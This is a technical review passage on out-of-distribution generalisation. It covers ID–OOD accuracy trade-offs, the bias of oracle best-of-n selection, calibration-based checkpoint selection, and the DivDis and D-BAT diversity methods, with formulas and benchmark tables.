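Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy. The relationship is close to linear once both accuracies are rescaled. They reported Camelyon17 as an exception, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Wenzel and others later fine-tuned many architectures on many datasets and also found cases with no clear trend, but none where OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose.

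Teney and colleagues think the earlier studies sampled too narrow a range of models. Different architectures often learn similar rules, so using many of them adds less variety than one might expect. Training every model for the same number of epochs hides changes during training. Plotting networks from different pretraining seeds together also hides the trend within each network, because the networks differ in overall OOD accuracy. To test this, Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for 10 epochs from their own results and plotted all ten networks together. The inverse trend disappeared, leaving a vertical line like one that Wenzel and others had reported.

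Selecting models by ID accuracy can also hide the trend. If a study keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy, it can't show that some of the discarded models did better on OOD data.

This explains Camelyon17 well but does not imply that inverse correlations are common. Miller and colleagues also evaluated networks after every epoch on several datasets, and the results stayed on the same rising line.

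Teney and colleagues looked for the pattern in five more datasets, recording accuracy after every epoch for ten seeds. They trained with ERM and other standard methods, without the diversity penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the trade-offs they found.

| Dataset | Task | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime abstracts | Assign papers from another period to 172 subjects | Clear trade-off |
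| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Pronounced trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with frozen features |
| WildTime Yearbook | Classify portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly rise together, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime MIMIC | Predict hospital readmission in another period | Mostly rise together |

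Newer work has found similar trade-offs in other settings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images. As the share of training examples with spurious correlations increased, accuracy rose on examples with unseen spurious correlations and fell on ordinary examples. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026) tested text classifiers on data with a spurious cue about actors. When the cue agreed with the label, ERM scored 87.0% and a method designed to find rules that hold across environments scored 72.6%. When the cue contradicted the label, ERM scored lower than the other method, at 57.4% against 67.1%.

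### The best of 64

Papers often avoid the selection problem by reporting only the collection's best OOD test score (oracle selection). This measures whether the collection contains a model that suits that test. Teney and colleagues used oracle selection for the collages so that a poor selection rule would not obscure a good training method. However, oracle selection also favours methods that make the scores more variable.

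Suppose the scores of $n$ models are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is

$$\mu+m_n\sigma,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The multiplier $m_n$ is 0 for one model, about 1.63 for 12 and about 2.34 for 64. If 64 models average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best should score about 72.3%. A regulariser that raises the standard deviation to 3 points and leaves the average alone would raise the best score to about 77%. A model picked at random would be no better than before, and the worst would be about 4.7 points lower.

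Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, but the formula helps interpret published results. For the activity-recognition models in the previous section, it implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points both with and without the penalty, so the penalty did not widen the spread.

In the Camelyon17 tumour-detection experiment from Teney and colleagues' *Predicting is not Understanding*, ordinary heads all scored close to 68.4%. The best of 12 heads scored 74.6% when a penalty made their gradients orthogonal, and 81.6% when the method also restricted the gradients to natural variation. Making the gradients orthogonal spread the scores both above and below the ordinary result. If the average had stayed at 68.4%, a standard deviation of about 8 points would be enough for the best of 12 heads to reach 81.6%.

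A fair comparison gives the baseline as many attempts as the diverse models. If the best of 64 diverse models is compared with one ordinary model, the regulariser gets credit for a gain of $2.34\sigma$ that picking the best of 64 ordinary models would also give. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) therefore proposes reporting the expected best of $n$ runs, with the same $n$ for every method. *Show Your Work* (2019) estimates the expected best validation score for each number of training settings tried. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the best score kept rising throughout searches of 200 trials, and the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle than the scores did.

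Oracle selection would add almost nothing to a baseline of twelve ordinary heads on the same frozen network, since they all score about the same, but it would add a lot to a baseline of twelve complete networks trained from different seeds. With the benchmark's mean of 70.3% and standard deviation of 6.4 points, the expected best score of the twelve networks is $70.3+1.63\times6.4\approx80.7\%$. This is a rough estimate from ten runs, but it suggests that plain ERM with enough seeds could nearly match the diverse heads under oracle selection, although the heads would take much less compute to train.

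### Real differences and test-set noise

A wider spread is useful if some models really are better, but part of any spread comes from the limited size of the test set. For a model with true accuracy $p$, the measured accuracy on $N$ independent test images has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $N=1{,}000$, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If 64 equally good models made unrelated mistakes, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.4 points better than it was. This overestimate is smaller when the models make many of the same mistakes.

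This noise can account for almost all the variation between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of CIFAR-10 networks whose test accuracy differed by more than a point. But after 64 epochs of training, the network that did best on one part of the test data was no better than average on the other. Researchers can run the same check on a diverse collection by choosing the model on one part of the OOD data and reporting its score on the rest.

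The differences on Camelyon17 largely pass this test. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's patches, about 850, and found a correlation of 0.9987 between the models' accuracy on those patches and their accuracy on the test set. However, the best model for the fourth hospital was usually not the best for the fifth. Each model suits some hospitals better than others, so a high oracle score at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will do well at another.

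### Ways to select a model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. It compared methods under the same selection rules and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best of them.

Labelled examples from the new distribution are the most direct solution, and the 1% experiment suggests that a few hundred may be enough. But those labels came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test set. *WILDS* points out that in practice nobody would have labels for a random sample of a slide's patches and none for the rest. A hospital would more likely label one or two whole slides, which might not represent the others. DivDis, the subject of the next section, reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples to label.

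Experts can also inspect explanations of the models' predictions. In one example from Teney and colleagues, three models gave the same answer to a question about whether a man was wearing glasses, but heat maps showed that they relied on different parts of the photograph. Someone who knows the task could reject a model that relied on the wrong part. Judging models this way seems harder for tissue slides, because a heat map shows which region affected a prediction but not whether the model used the shape of the cells or the colour of the stain.

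Calibration is attractive because it can be measured without target data. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proposes choosing, from the models with high enough ID accuracy, the one with the lowest calibration error across the training environments.

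*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested a similar rule on 540 training runs covering five training methods and three image benchmarks. Each run saved 51 copies of the model, called checkpoints, from different points in training. The rule kept the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the run's best ID accuracy, then ranked them by calibration error and by the probability they gave to the correct labels.

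Among these near-best checkpoints, ID accuracy barely predicted which would do best on the target data, with average rank correlations of −0.05, 0.14 and 0.07 on the three benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that Liu and colleagues had not used to develop the rule, selecting checkpoints with it gave more reliable predicted probabilities than selecting by ID accuracy alone. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.50. The rule lowered accuracy by at least one point in 76 of the 540 runs.

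Selecting models by calibration alone worked poorly. On one benchmark, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error selected the untrained model in 94% of runs, and target accuracy averaged 2.55%. An untrained model can be well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both low. The accuracy filter excludes such models, but on Camelyon17 a filter that strict could also remove the diverse models that have lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

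Liu and colleagues also proved that no rule using only ID data can always choose the most accurate model. If two checkpoints label an input differently, the target distribution could consist of that input alone, with either label correct. The ID data are identical in both cases, so any rule must fail in at least one. Such a rule can still work when the shift is limited in some known way.

Averaging several checkpoints may work better than selecting one. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, averaging the checkpoints' weights and readjusting the network's normalisation gave 62.6% target accuracy, compared with 61.0% for selecting a single checkpoint with the calibration-based rule.

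## Making predictions statistically independent on unlabelled data (DivDis)

The gradient penalty compares heads at the training examples, where heads with different gradients may still follow the same rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis; Lee et al., released 2022, ICLR 2023) instead trains the heads to differ in their predictions on unlabelled target data, then uses a few labels to decide which head to keep.

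### The mutual-information loss

The network has one feature extractor and, by default, two heads, each a single linear layer. The extractor trains along with the heads, so it can learn features that a frozen extractor might lack. Each training step uses a batch of labelled training images and a batch of target images, so it takes roughly twice as much compute as an ordinary step.

On the target batch, DivDis penalises the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

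$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the average probability that head $i$ gives to label $a$ over the batch, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to $a$ times the probability that head $j$ gives to $b$, averaged over the batch. The loss is zero when $p_{ij}(a,b)=p_i(a)\,p_j(b)$ for every pair of labels, meaning that the predictions are statistically independent.

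Suppose the target photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by the background, each head's prediction determines the other's, and the mutual information is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If one classifies by the animal and the other by the background, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs on a quarter of the photographs, and the mutual information is zero.

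Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every input while using the same feature. The mutual information of such a pair is also 0.69, so DivDis doesn't reward it.

In a toy task with two input features, both heads resembled the ERM solution for about the first 100 training steps, while the error on the labels fell and the mutual information rose. The mutual information then fell, and the heads came to rely on different features.

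Comparing predictions also avoids a weakness of the gradient penalty. A trainable extractor can satisfy that penalty by copying the same information onto several channels, but heads that read different copies still make the same predictions, so their mutual information stays high. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on the four-block collages. With 16 heads on a shared extractor, the gradient penalty found only the MNIST digit and stayed near 50% on the other three test sets. DivDis averaged 73.5% with four heads, about the same as the gradient penalty with eight separate models but below the 78.5% that the penalty reached with 96 models. However, DivDis also used unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently.

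### Keeping the label proportions realistic

A head can also bring the mutual information to zero by ignoring the target images. If it answers "cow" every time, its answers reveal nothing about the other head's. It can do this and still fit the training set if something distinguishes the two sets of images, such as the stain colour at a new hospital. DivDis therefore adds a second term that compares each head's average predictions with an expected label distribution $p$:

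$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=\sum_a p_i(a)\,\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The user has to supply $p$, and the training set's label proportions are a natural choice if the target data probably have similar ones. With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ for the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labelled data, the full objective is

$$\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i).$$

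In the cow example, these terms tightly constrain the heads' answers. We can score each answer from $-1$ (certainly a camel) to $+1$ (certainly a cow), and assume that both heads are certain and correct on cows on grass and camels on sand. If each head's average score is zero, independence requires the product of the two scores to average zero too. The product is $1$ on the half of the photographs that resemble the training set, so it must average $-1$, its lowest possible value, on the other half. The heads must therefore give confident and opposite answers on every cow on sand and camel on grass. The animal and background rules do this, but more complicated pairs of rules could too.

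The calculation relies on a mix rate of one half. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy can drop by up to 30 percentage points when the target data differ from the mix a method works best on. A later method, ACE, trains models to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most.

### Choosing a head

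Lee and colleagues rank the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

and ask a person to label the inputs at the top of the list, 16 by default. They keep the head that gets the most of these right. This uses labels efficiently because two heads can differ in accuracy only through inputs on which they give different answers. In a two-class task, exactly one of them is right on each such input.

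On images that pair an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head. Labelling target images at random took about 32 labels, since many of them don't distinguish the heads. But random labelling has the practical advantage that people can do it before training starts.

Lee and colleagues also derive how many random labels are enough. With $N$ heads, and a gap of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best and second-best heads,

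$$m=\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels find the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two heads and 95% confidence, this gives 36 labels when $\Delta=0.5$ and 877 when $\Delta=0.1$. The larger number matters less than it seems to, because picking the wrong head costs little when the two are nearly equal.

The other option needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of an image that affect a head's prediction. On one training image from the digit-and-photograph task, both heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. A person who knows that the photograph is the intended feature can choose between the heads using that one image. Software could make the same comparison if someone had already marked the relevant object in the training images.

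### Complete spurious correlations

DivDis did best on complete spurious correlations, the problem it was designed for. With two heads and 16 target labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 82.4%. The ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, and Lee and colleagues' implementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4%. That implementation had only two heads, although Teney and colleagues had used up to 96.

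Lee and colleagues made five more training sets the same way, by removing the examples that contradict a spurious feature. In MultiNLI-CC, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are spuriously associated with contradiction. The CelebA-CC sets contain photographs of celebrities. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, and JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a second model with more weight on the examples that the first model misclassified.

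| Training set (intended / spurious feature) | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis without $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| MultiNLI-CC (meaning / negation) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| CelebA-CC-1 (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC-2 (attractive / smiling) | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
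| CelebA-CC-3 (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 34.0 | 83.7 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 67.4 | 73.5 |

JTT and Group DRO work by giving more weight to exceptions, and these training sets have none, so their low scores are unsurprising. DivDis's failure to match plain ERM on wavy hair is more informative. ERM already averaged 87.0% there, so the intended feature was probably easy to learn, and DivDis had little to gain by changing the heads.

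Removing the label-proportion term lowered performance by about 4 to 6 points on four of the datasets and made almost no difference on the other two. Heads that give every target image the same label therefore seem to be rare on these data. The exact proportions also matter little. On Waterbirds, setting the expected share of one class to 10% still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

On the digit-and-photograph images, DivDis scored over 75% when the correlation was complete, while ERM, JTT and Group DRO stayed at chance. Its advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues added training images that broke the correlation, and disappeared when the training and target distributions were the same.

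### Ordinary benchmarks

The original Waterbirds and CelebA training sets contain some exceptions to the spurious rule. On Waterbirds, DivDis (85.6%) and JTT (86.7%) scored about the same when the researchers tuned both methods on worst-group accuracy, which requires validation data with group labels. When the researchers tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 62.5%, while DivDis fell only to 81.0%.

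DivDis did much worse on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and gender is the spurious feature. It scored 55.0% whether or not it was tuned with group labels. When tuned with group labels, JTT scored 81.1%, and two other methods also beat DivDis. Without group labels, JTT scored only 40.6%, so DivDis was the better choice for someone who didn't know the groups.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads won't become diverse if only one rule can fit the training data. The exceptions in CelebA rule out a head that uses gender alone, but Waterbirds has exceptions too, so this can't fully explain the poor result.

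On both datasets, the settings of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that gave high accuracy on held-out training-distribution data also gave high worst-group accuracy on the target data. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can tune DivDis without target labels. That may not work on every dataset, since Teney and colleagues found that the models with the best ID accuracy on Camelyon17 were often not the most accurate on data from a new hospital.

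Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Camelyon17, where it scored 90.4% at the test hospital. The next-best method in their table is Noisy Student, at 86.7%, in which one model labels the unlabelled images and a new model then trains on them. They took the other methods' scores from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), but left out that paper's best result, 91.4% for SwAV, which learns features from unlabelled images before training on labels and uses no diversity regulariser. SwAV and DivDis are practically tied, since each has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The table also omits ERM with random changes to the training images, including changes of colour, which scored 82.0%, compared with 70.8% without them.

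The comparison isn't entirely like for like. The other methods used images from the test hospital, while DivDis used unlabelled images from the benchmark's validation set, which comes from a different hospital. On the other hand, DivDis used labels from the new distribution to choose between its heads.

### What the target data and labels contribute

The labels alone explain little of the gain on Waterbirds-CC. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%. Choosing between two networks can't help much if both rely on the background.

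They also gave two rival methods between 4 and 128 labelled target examples on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The first adds the examples, all of which contradict the spurious feature, to the training set and trains by ERM. The second, deep feature reweighting, trains a network by ERM and then retrains its last layer on target examples spread evenly over the groups. DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128. It also needed fewer labels than they did when it picked the inputs to label at random, so its choice of inputs wasn't the main reason.

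But neither baseline used the unlabelled target images, so the comparison shows that DivDis makes good use of labels but doesn't separate the effect of the diversity regulariser from that of the extra images. A fairer baseline would have used both the images and the labels. Self-labelling methods might not have helped on Waterbirds-CC, though, since a model that relies on the background would also label the target images by background.

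An experiment on chest X-rays comes closer to separating the two effects. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images. For patients without a drain, the AUC was 0.717 with ERM, 0.721 with pseudo-labelling and 0.737 with DivDis. The diversity regulariser seems to add a little beyond what the unlabelled images provide. However, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that drains were present in half of the relevant cases, which requires knowing about the spurious feature in advance.

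Later work by some of the same researchers did without target data during training. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, trained many heads on a shared network with no diversity regulariser. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads different. The method then gives head $k$ a weight based on its number of errors $E_k$ on a few labelled target examples:

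$$w_k=\frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}.$$

On Camelyon17, this raised accuracy from 71.5% with equal weights to 75.2%, but it brought no improvement on four other datasets from the same benchmark. Retraining the network on the labels worked less well than this with 4 or 8 examples, and better with more.

The gap between 75.2% and DivDis's 90.4% suggests that the unlabelled images matter a great deal on Camelyon17, although the two experiments differ in other ways. SwAV's 91.4% also suggests this, because it used such images without training models to differ. Target labels can be useful without unlabelled images if the features are suitable. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) learned a small set of orthogonal features from the training data, fitted a classifier to them with 4 to 256 target labels, and beat ordinary last-layer retraining by 5% to 15%.

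### Which inputs to label

Research on active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, gives a reason to request labels where heads disagree instead of where one model is uncertain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) showed how standard methods, which request labels for the inputs the model is least certain about, fail when the model has learned a spurious feature. A model that classifies animals by background confidently labels the cow in the desert a camel, so these methods never request the label that would correct it.

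If one head based its predictions on the animal and the other on the background, DivDis would put the desert cow near the top of its list of examples to query. The querying step therefore works only if the diversity training has succeeded. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues did not test DivDis itself.

Their solution uses the source of each input, such as the hospital it came from. They average the model's uncertainty over all the unlabelled inputs from each source, then request labels from the source with the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of individual confident mistakes, and they prove that a simple linear model is, on average, more uncertain about examples that break the spurious correlation.

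On coloured digits, this method needed 67 labels to reach 60% worst-group accuracy, while the best existing approach, which labels an equal number of examples from every source, needed 257. On Camelyon17, it needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, while existing methods needed at least 322. The gain on CelebA was small, and the advantage on coloured digits shrank when each source contained a mixture of typical and exceptional examples.

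These label counts can't be compared with DivDis's 16 labels, because Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues used theirs to train a classifier rather than to choose between already trained heads. They also drew labels from all five hospitals, so the Camelyon17 result doesn't measure performance at a hospital the model has never seen.

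## Making models disagree on unlabelled data (D-BAT)

In *Agree to Disagree* (released 2022, ICLR 2023), Pagliardini and colleagues proposed Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT). It trains a first model by ERM, then a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled OOD inputs. The idea of training for disagreement comes from a bound on how wrong the first model could be. D-BAT compares the models' predictions one image at a time, whereas DivDis measures diversity over a whole batch of target images.

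### Bounding an error without labels

Let $h_1$ be the first model, $h_{\mathrm{ood}}$ the true labelling of the OOD distribution, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ood}}(h,h')$ the share of OOD inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. The first model's OOD error is then $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ood}}(h_1,h_{\mathrm{ood}})$, which nobody can compute without OOD labels.

Now let $\mathcal{H}_t^\star$ be the set of models that fit the training distribution as well as possible, and assume that one of them, $h^\star$, is also optimal on the new distribution. Since $h^\star$ labels the OOD inputs correctly, the first model's error equals its disagreement with $h^\star$. That can't exceed its largest disagreement with any model in the set:

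$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ood}}(h_1,h_{\mathrm{ood}})=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ood}}(h_1,h^\star)\le\max_{h_2\in\mathcal{H}_t^\star}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ood}}(h_1,h_2).$$

Finding the right-hand side requires no OOD labels, only a model that fits the training data and otherwise disagrees with $h_1$ as much as possible. D-BAT trains such a model. The assumption fails if the labels change meaning, for instance if doctors at a new hospital use the tumour label for some tissue that the training hospitals labelled healthy.

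Suppose the OOD photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and $h_1$ is the background rule. Every model that fits the training data gives the same answers as $h_1$ on cows on grass and camels on sand, so it can disagree with $h_1$ on at most half the photographs. The bound is therefore 50%, which is the background rule's true error. But it is also 50% for the animal rule, whose true error is zero, so it can't show which rule is right, or that the second model is better than the first. Pagliardini and colleagues' argument for better accuracy is looser. They say that one of the models is more likely to lie near the true labelling if the models spread out as far as possible over the solutions that fit the training data.

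Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested a closely related bound. They trained a linear classifier on a network's features to agree with the network on ID data and disagree with it on target data. To get the bound, they added the increase in disagreement from ID to target data to the network's ID error, plus a margin for sampling error. Across 11 image benchmarks, the true error never exceeded the bound. However, the bound was loose, averaging 28 percentage points above the true error for networks trained without methods that make the two distributions look alike. Four competing estimators came within 7 to 11 points for those networks, but underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases.

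### The agreement loss

For a two-class task, let $p_i^{(y)}$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to class $y$ on an unlabelled input $\tilde{x}$. The agreement loss is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the probability that two labels differ when they are drawn independently, one from each model's predictions. If both models give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the sum is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$ and the loss is 1.71. If the second model gives "cow" only 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. If it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.69, so training favours a second model that confidently contradicts the first over one that is undecided.

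With $N$ labelled examples and a weight $\alpha$, the second model minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(h_2(x),y)+\alpha\sum_{\tilde{x}}\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is now the ordinary classification loss.

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the models predicts, groups all the others into a single "not this class" category, and applies the same formula. The predicted class can come from either model, and both versions worked well in the experiments.

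The loss has a separate term for each image, so it works on small batches, whereas mutual information requires enough images to estimate how two models' predictions vary together. Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. In a toy test where the two rules contradicted each other on every unlabelled point, maximising disagreement produced the second rule, while minimising mutual information produced a mixture of the two. This result depends on the data used. If the rules differed on half the points, they would be statistically independent, so the second rule would also minimise mutual information.

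### One model after another

The derivation doesn't require training the models in sequence, but Pagliardini and colleagues found simultaneous training unstable. In a two-dimensional example, simultaneous training produced two relatively simple models, but they were more complex than the two from sequential training. Sequential training also keeps the ordinary ERM solution, which is useful because the simplest feature may be the intended one.

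Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty had worked badly when models were trained one after another, because each new model could switch to another pixel of the same digit. D-BAT penalises that switch, since the new model would still make the same predictions. For a larger ensemble, each new model's agreement loss is averaged over all the earlier models. The models are complete networks without a shared feature extractor, so the second can learn features that the first discarded, but each one needs a full training run.

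### What the theorem covers

Pagliardini and colleagues proved, in a very small setting, that disagreement leads a model to use a new feature. Each input has a colour $C$ and a shape $S$, each either 0 or 1, and in training both always equal the label. The first model predicts $C$. The unlabelled inputs are the two combinations missing from training, in equal numbers.

On the input with $C=1$ and $S=0$, the first model answers 1, so the second minimises the agreement loss by answering 0. On the input with $C=0$ and $S=1$, the second model answers 1 for the same reason. The training labels fix its answers on the other two combinations, so it follows the shape rule on all four.

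This example leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. It has only four possible inputs, so it doesn't matter what a network finds easy to learn. It has no third feature, and nothing else distinguishes the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs. It also works only if the first model follows colour alone. If the first model answered 1 only when colour and shape were both 1, the second would answer 1 when either was, and neither would follow a single feature. Sequential training therefore relies on the simplicity bias to produce a first model that follows a single feature, and this dependence comes up again with ACE.

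### Shortcut datasets

The first experiments trained small convolutional networks on three datasets in which a spurious feature perfectly predicts the label during training. In C-MNIST, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour. M/F-Dominoes joins an image of a 0 or 1 to an image of a coat or dress, and M/C-Dominoes joins a 0 or 1 to a car or truck. At test time, the colour in C-MNIST and the 0 or 1 in the Dominoes datasets are random.

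In one set of runs, the unlabelled images came from the test distribution. In the other, they showed different classes. For a model trained on the digits 0 to 4, they were the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. For other tasks, they were images of a 0 or 1 joined to clothes, animals or vehicles that the task did not include. The table gives the accuracy of single models in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
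|---|---|---|---|
| C-MNIST | 12.3 (27.1 with five digits) | 90.2 | 90.1 (five digits) |
| M/F-Dominoes | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| M/C-Dominoes | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

The unlabelled images therefore don't have to show the classes of interest, at least when the second feature is fairly easy to learn. For cars and trucks, the hardest of the three, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images didn't show those classes.

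These scores are for the better of two models, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose by accuracy on labelled validation images. The spurious feature was random in those images too, so the choice used labels from the shifted distribution. This is more realistic than choosing by test-set accuracy, but it requires more than the original training data.

### Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17

The experiments on natural images used larger ResNets. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The unlabelled images were either photographs or artworks. For Waterbirds, they used the original version, which has exceptions to the background rule, and the scores are average rather than worst-group accuracy. Every ensemble has two models.

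| Dataset (unlabelled images) | Single, ERM | Single, D-BAT | Ensemble, ERM | Ensemble, D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (test distribution) | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home (test distribution) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Office-Home (artworks) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Camelyon17 (test hospital) | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17 (another hospital) | 80.3 | 88.8 | 80.9 | 85.9 |

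On Office-Home, D-BAT made little or no difference to single models. Its ensembles gained 0.6 or 0.7 points, about as much as the variation between runs, and averaging two ERM models gained more than that. The training set has 65 classes and several styles, so there may be no single shortcut for a second model to avoid.

The gain is by far the largest on Camelyon17. The best single model there beats the ensemble, presumably because the ensemble's average includes the weaker first model. DivDis scored 90.4% on the same test hospital using unlabelled images from the validation hospital, so the fair comparison is with D-BAT's 88.8%, not its 93.1%.

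It is less clear that disagreement produced the Camelyon17 gain. The best weight $\alpha$ on the validation data was $10^{-6}$, the smallest value tried. At that weight, an unlabelled image pushes the second model's output at most a millionth as hard as a badly misclassified training image does. A ResNet also normalises its activations using the images in each batch, so passing unlabelled slides through the network might help it adapt to new stains even without the disagreement penalty. A run with $\alpha=0$ and the same unlabelled batches would separate the two effects.

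Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for choosing small weights on the disagreement term. Large networks can more easily disagree without learning a new feature. Also, when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, the first model is right about many of them, so a large weight trains the second model to make mistakes.

### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble whose members disagree on unfamiliar inputs should be less confident there. To test this, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data. They then tested the ensembles on blends of a 0 and a 1 in varying proportions, including some extrapolated beyond either digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the extrapolated blends, though how uncertain varied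 a lot between runs.

In a second test, ensembles of four networks learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as unlabelled data. The ensembles were then shown photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their top answer a probability above 0.9, as did MC-Dropout, which averages the predictions of one network with random units switched off. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' top probabilities were below 0.7. Their accuracy on the five familiar classes was only slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles. But the other two methods didn't use the unlabelled photographs, so the test doesn't show whether disagreement makes better use of them than a simpler method would, such as training one network to be unsure about them.

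The same principle is still used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (August 2026) trains the heads of one network to agree on clean remote-sensing images and disagree on blurred ones. It blurs each training image with probability 0.3, so it doesn't need a separate unlabelled dataset.

### Disagreeing by recognising the dataset

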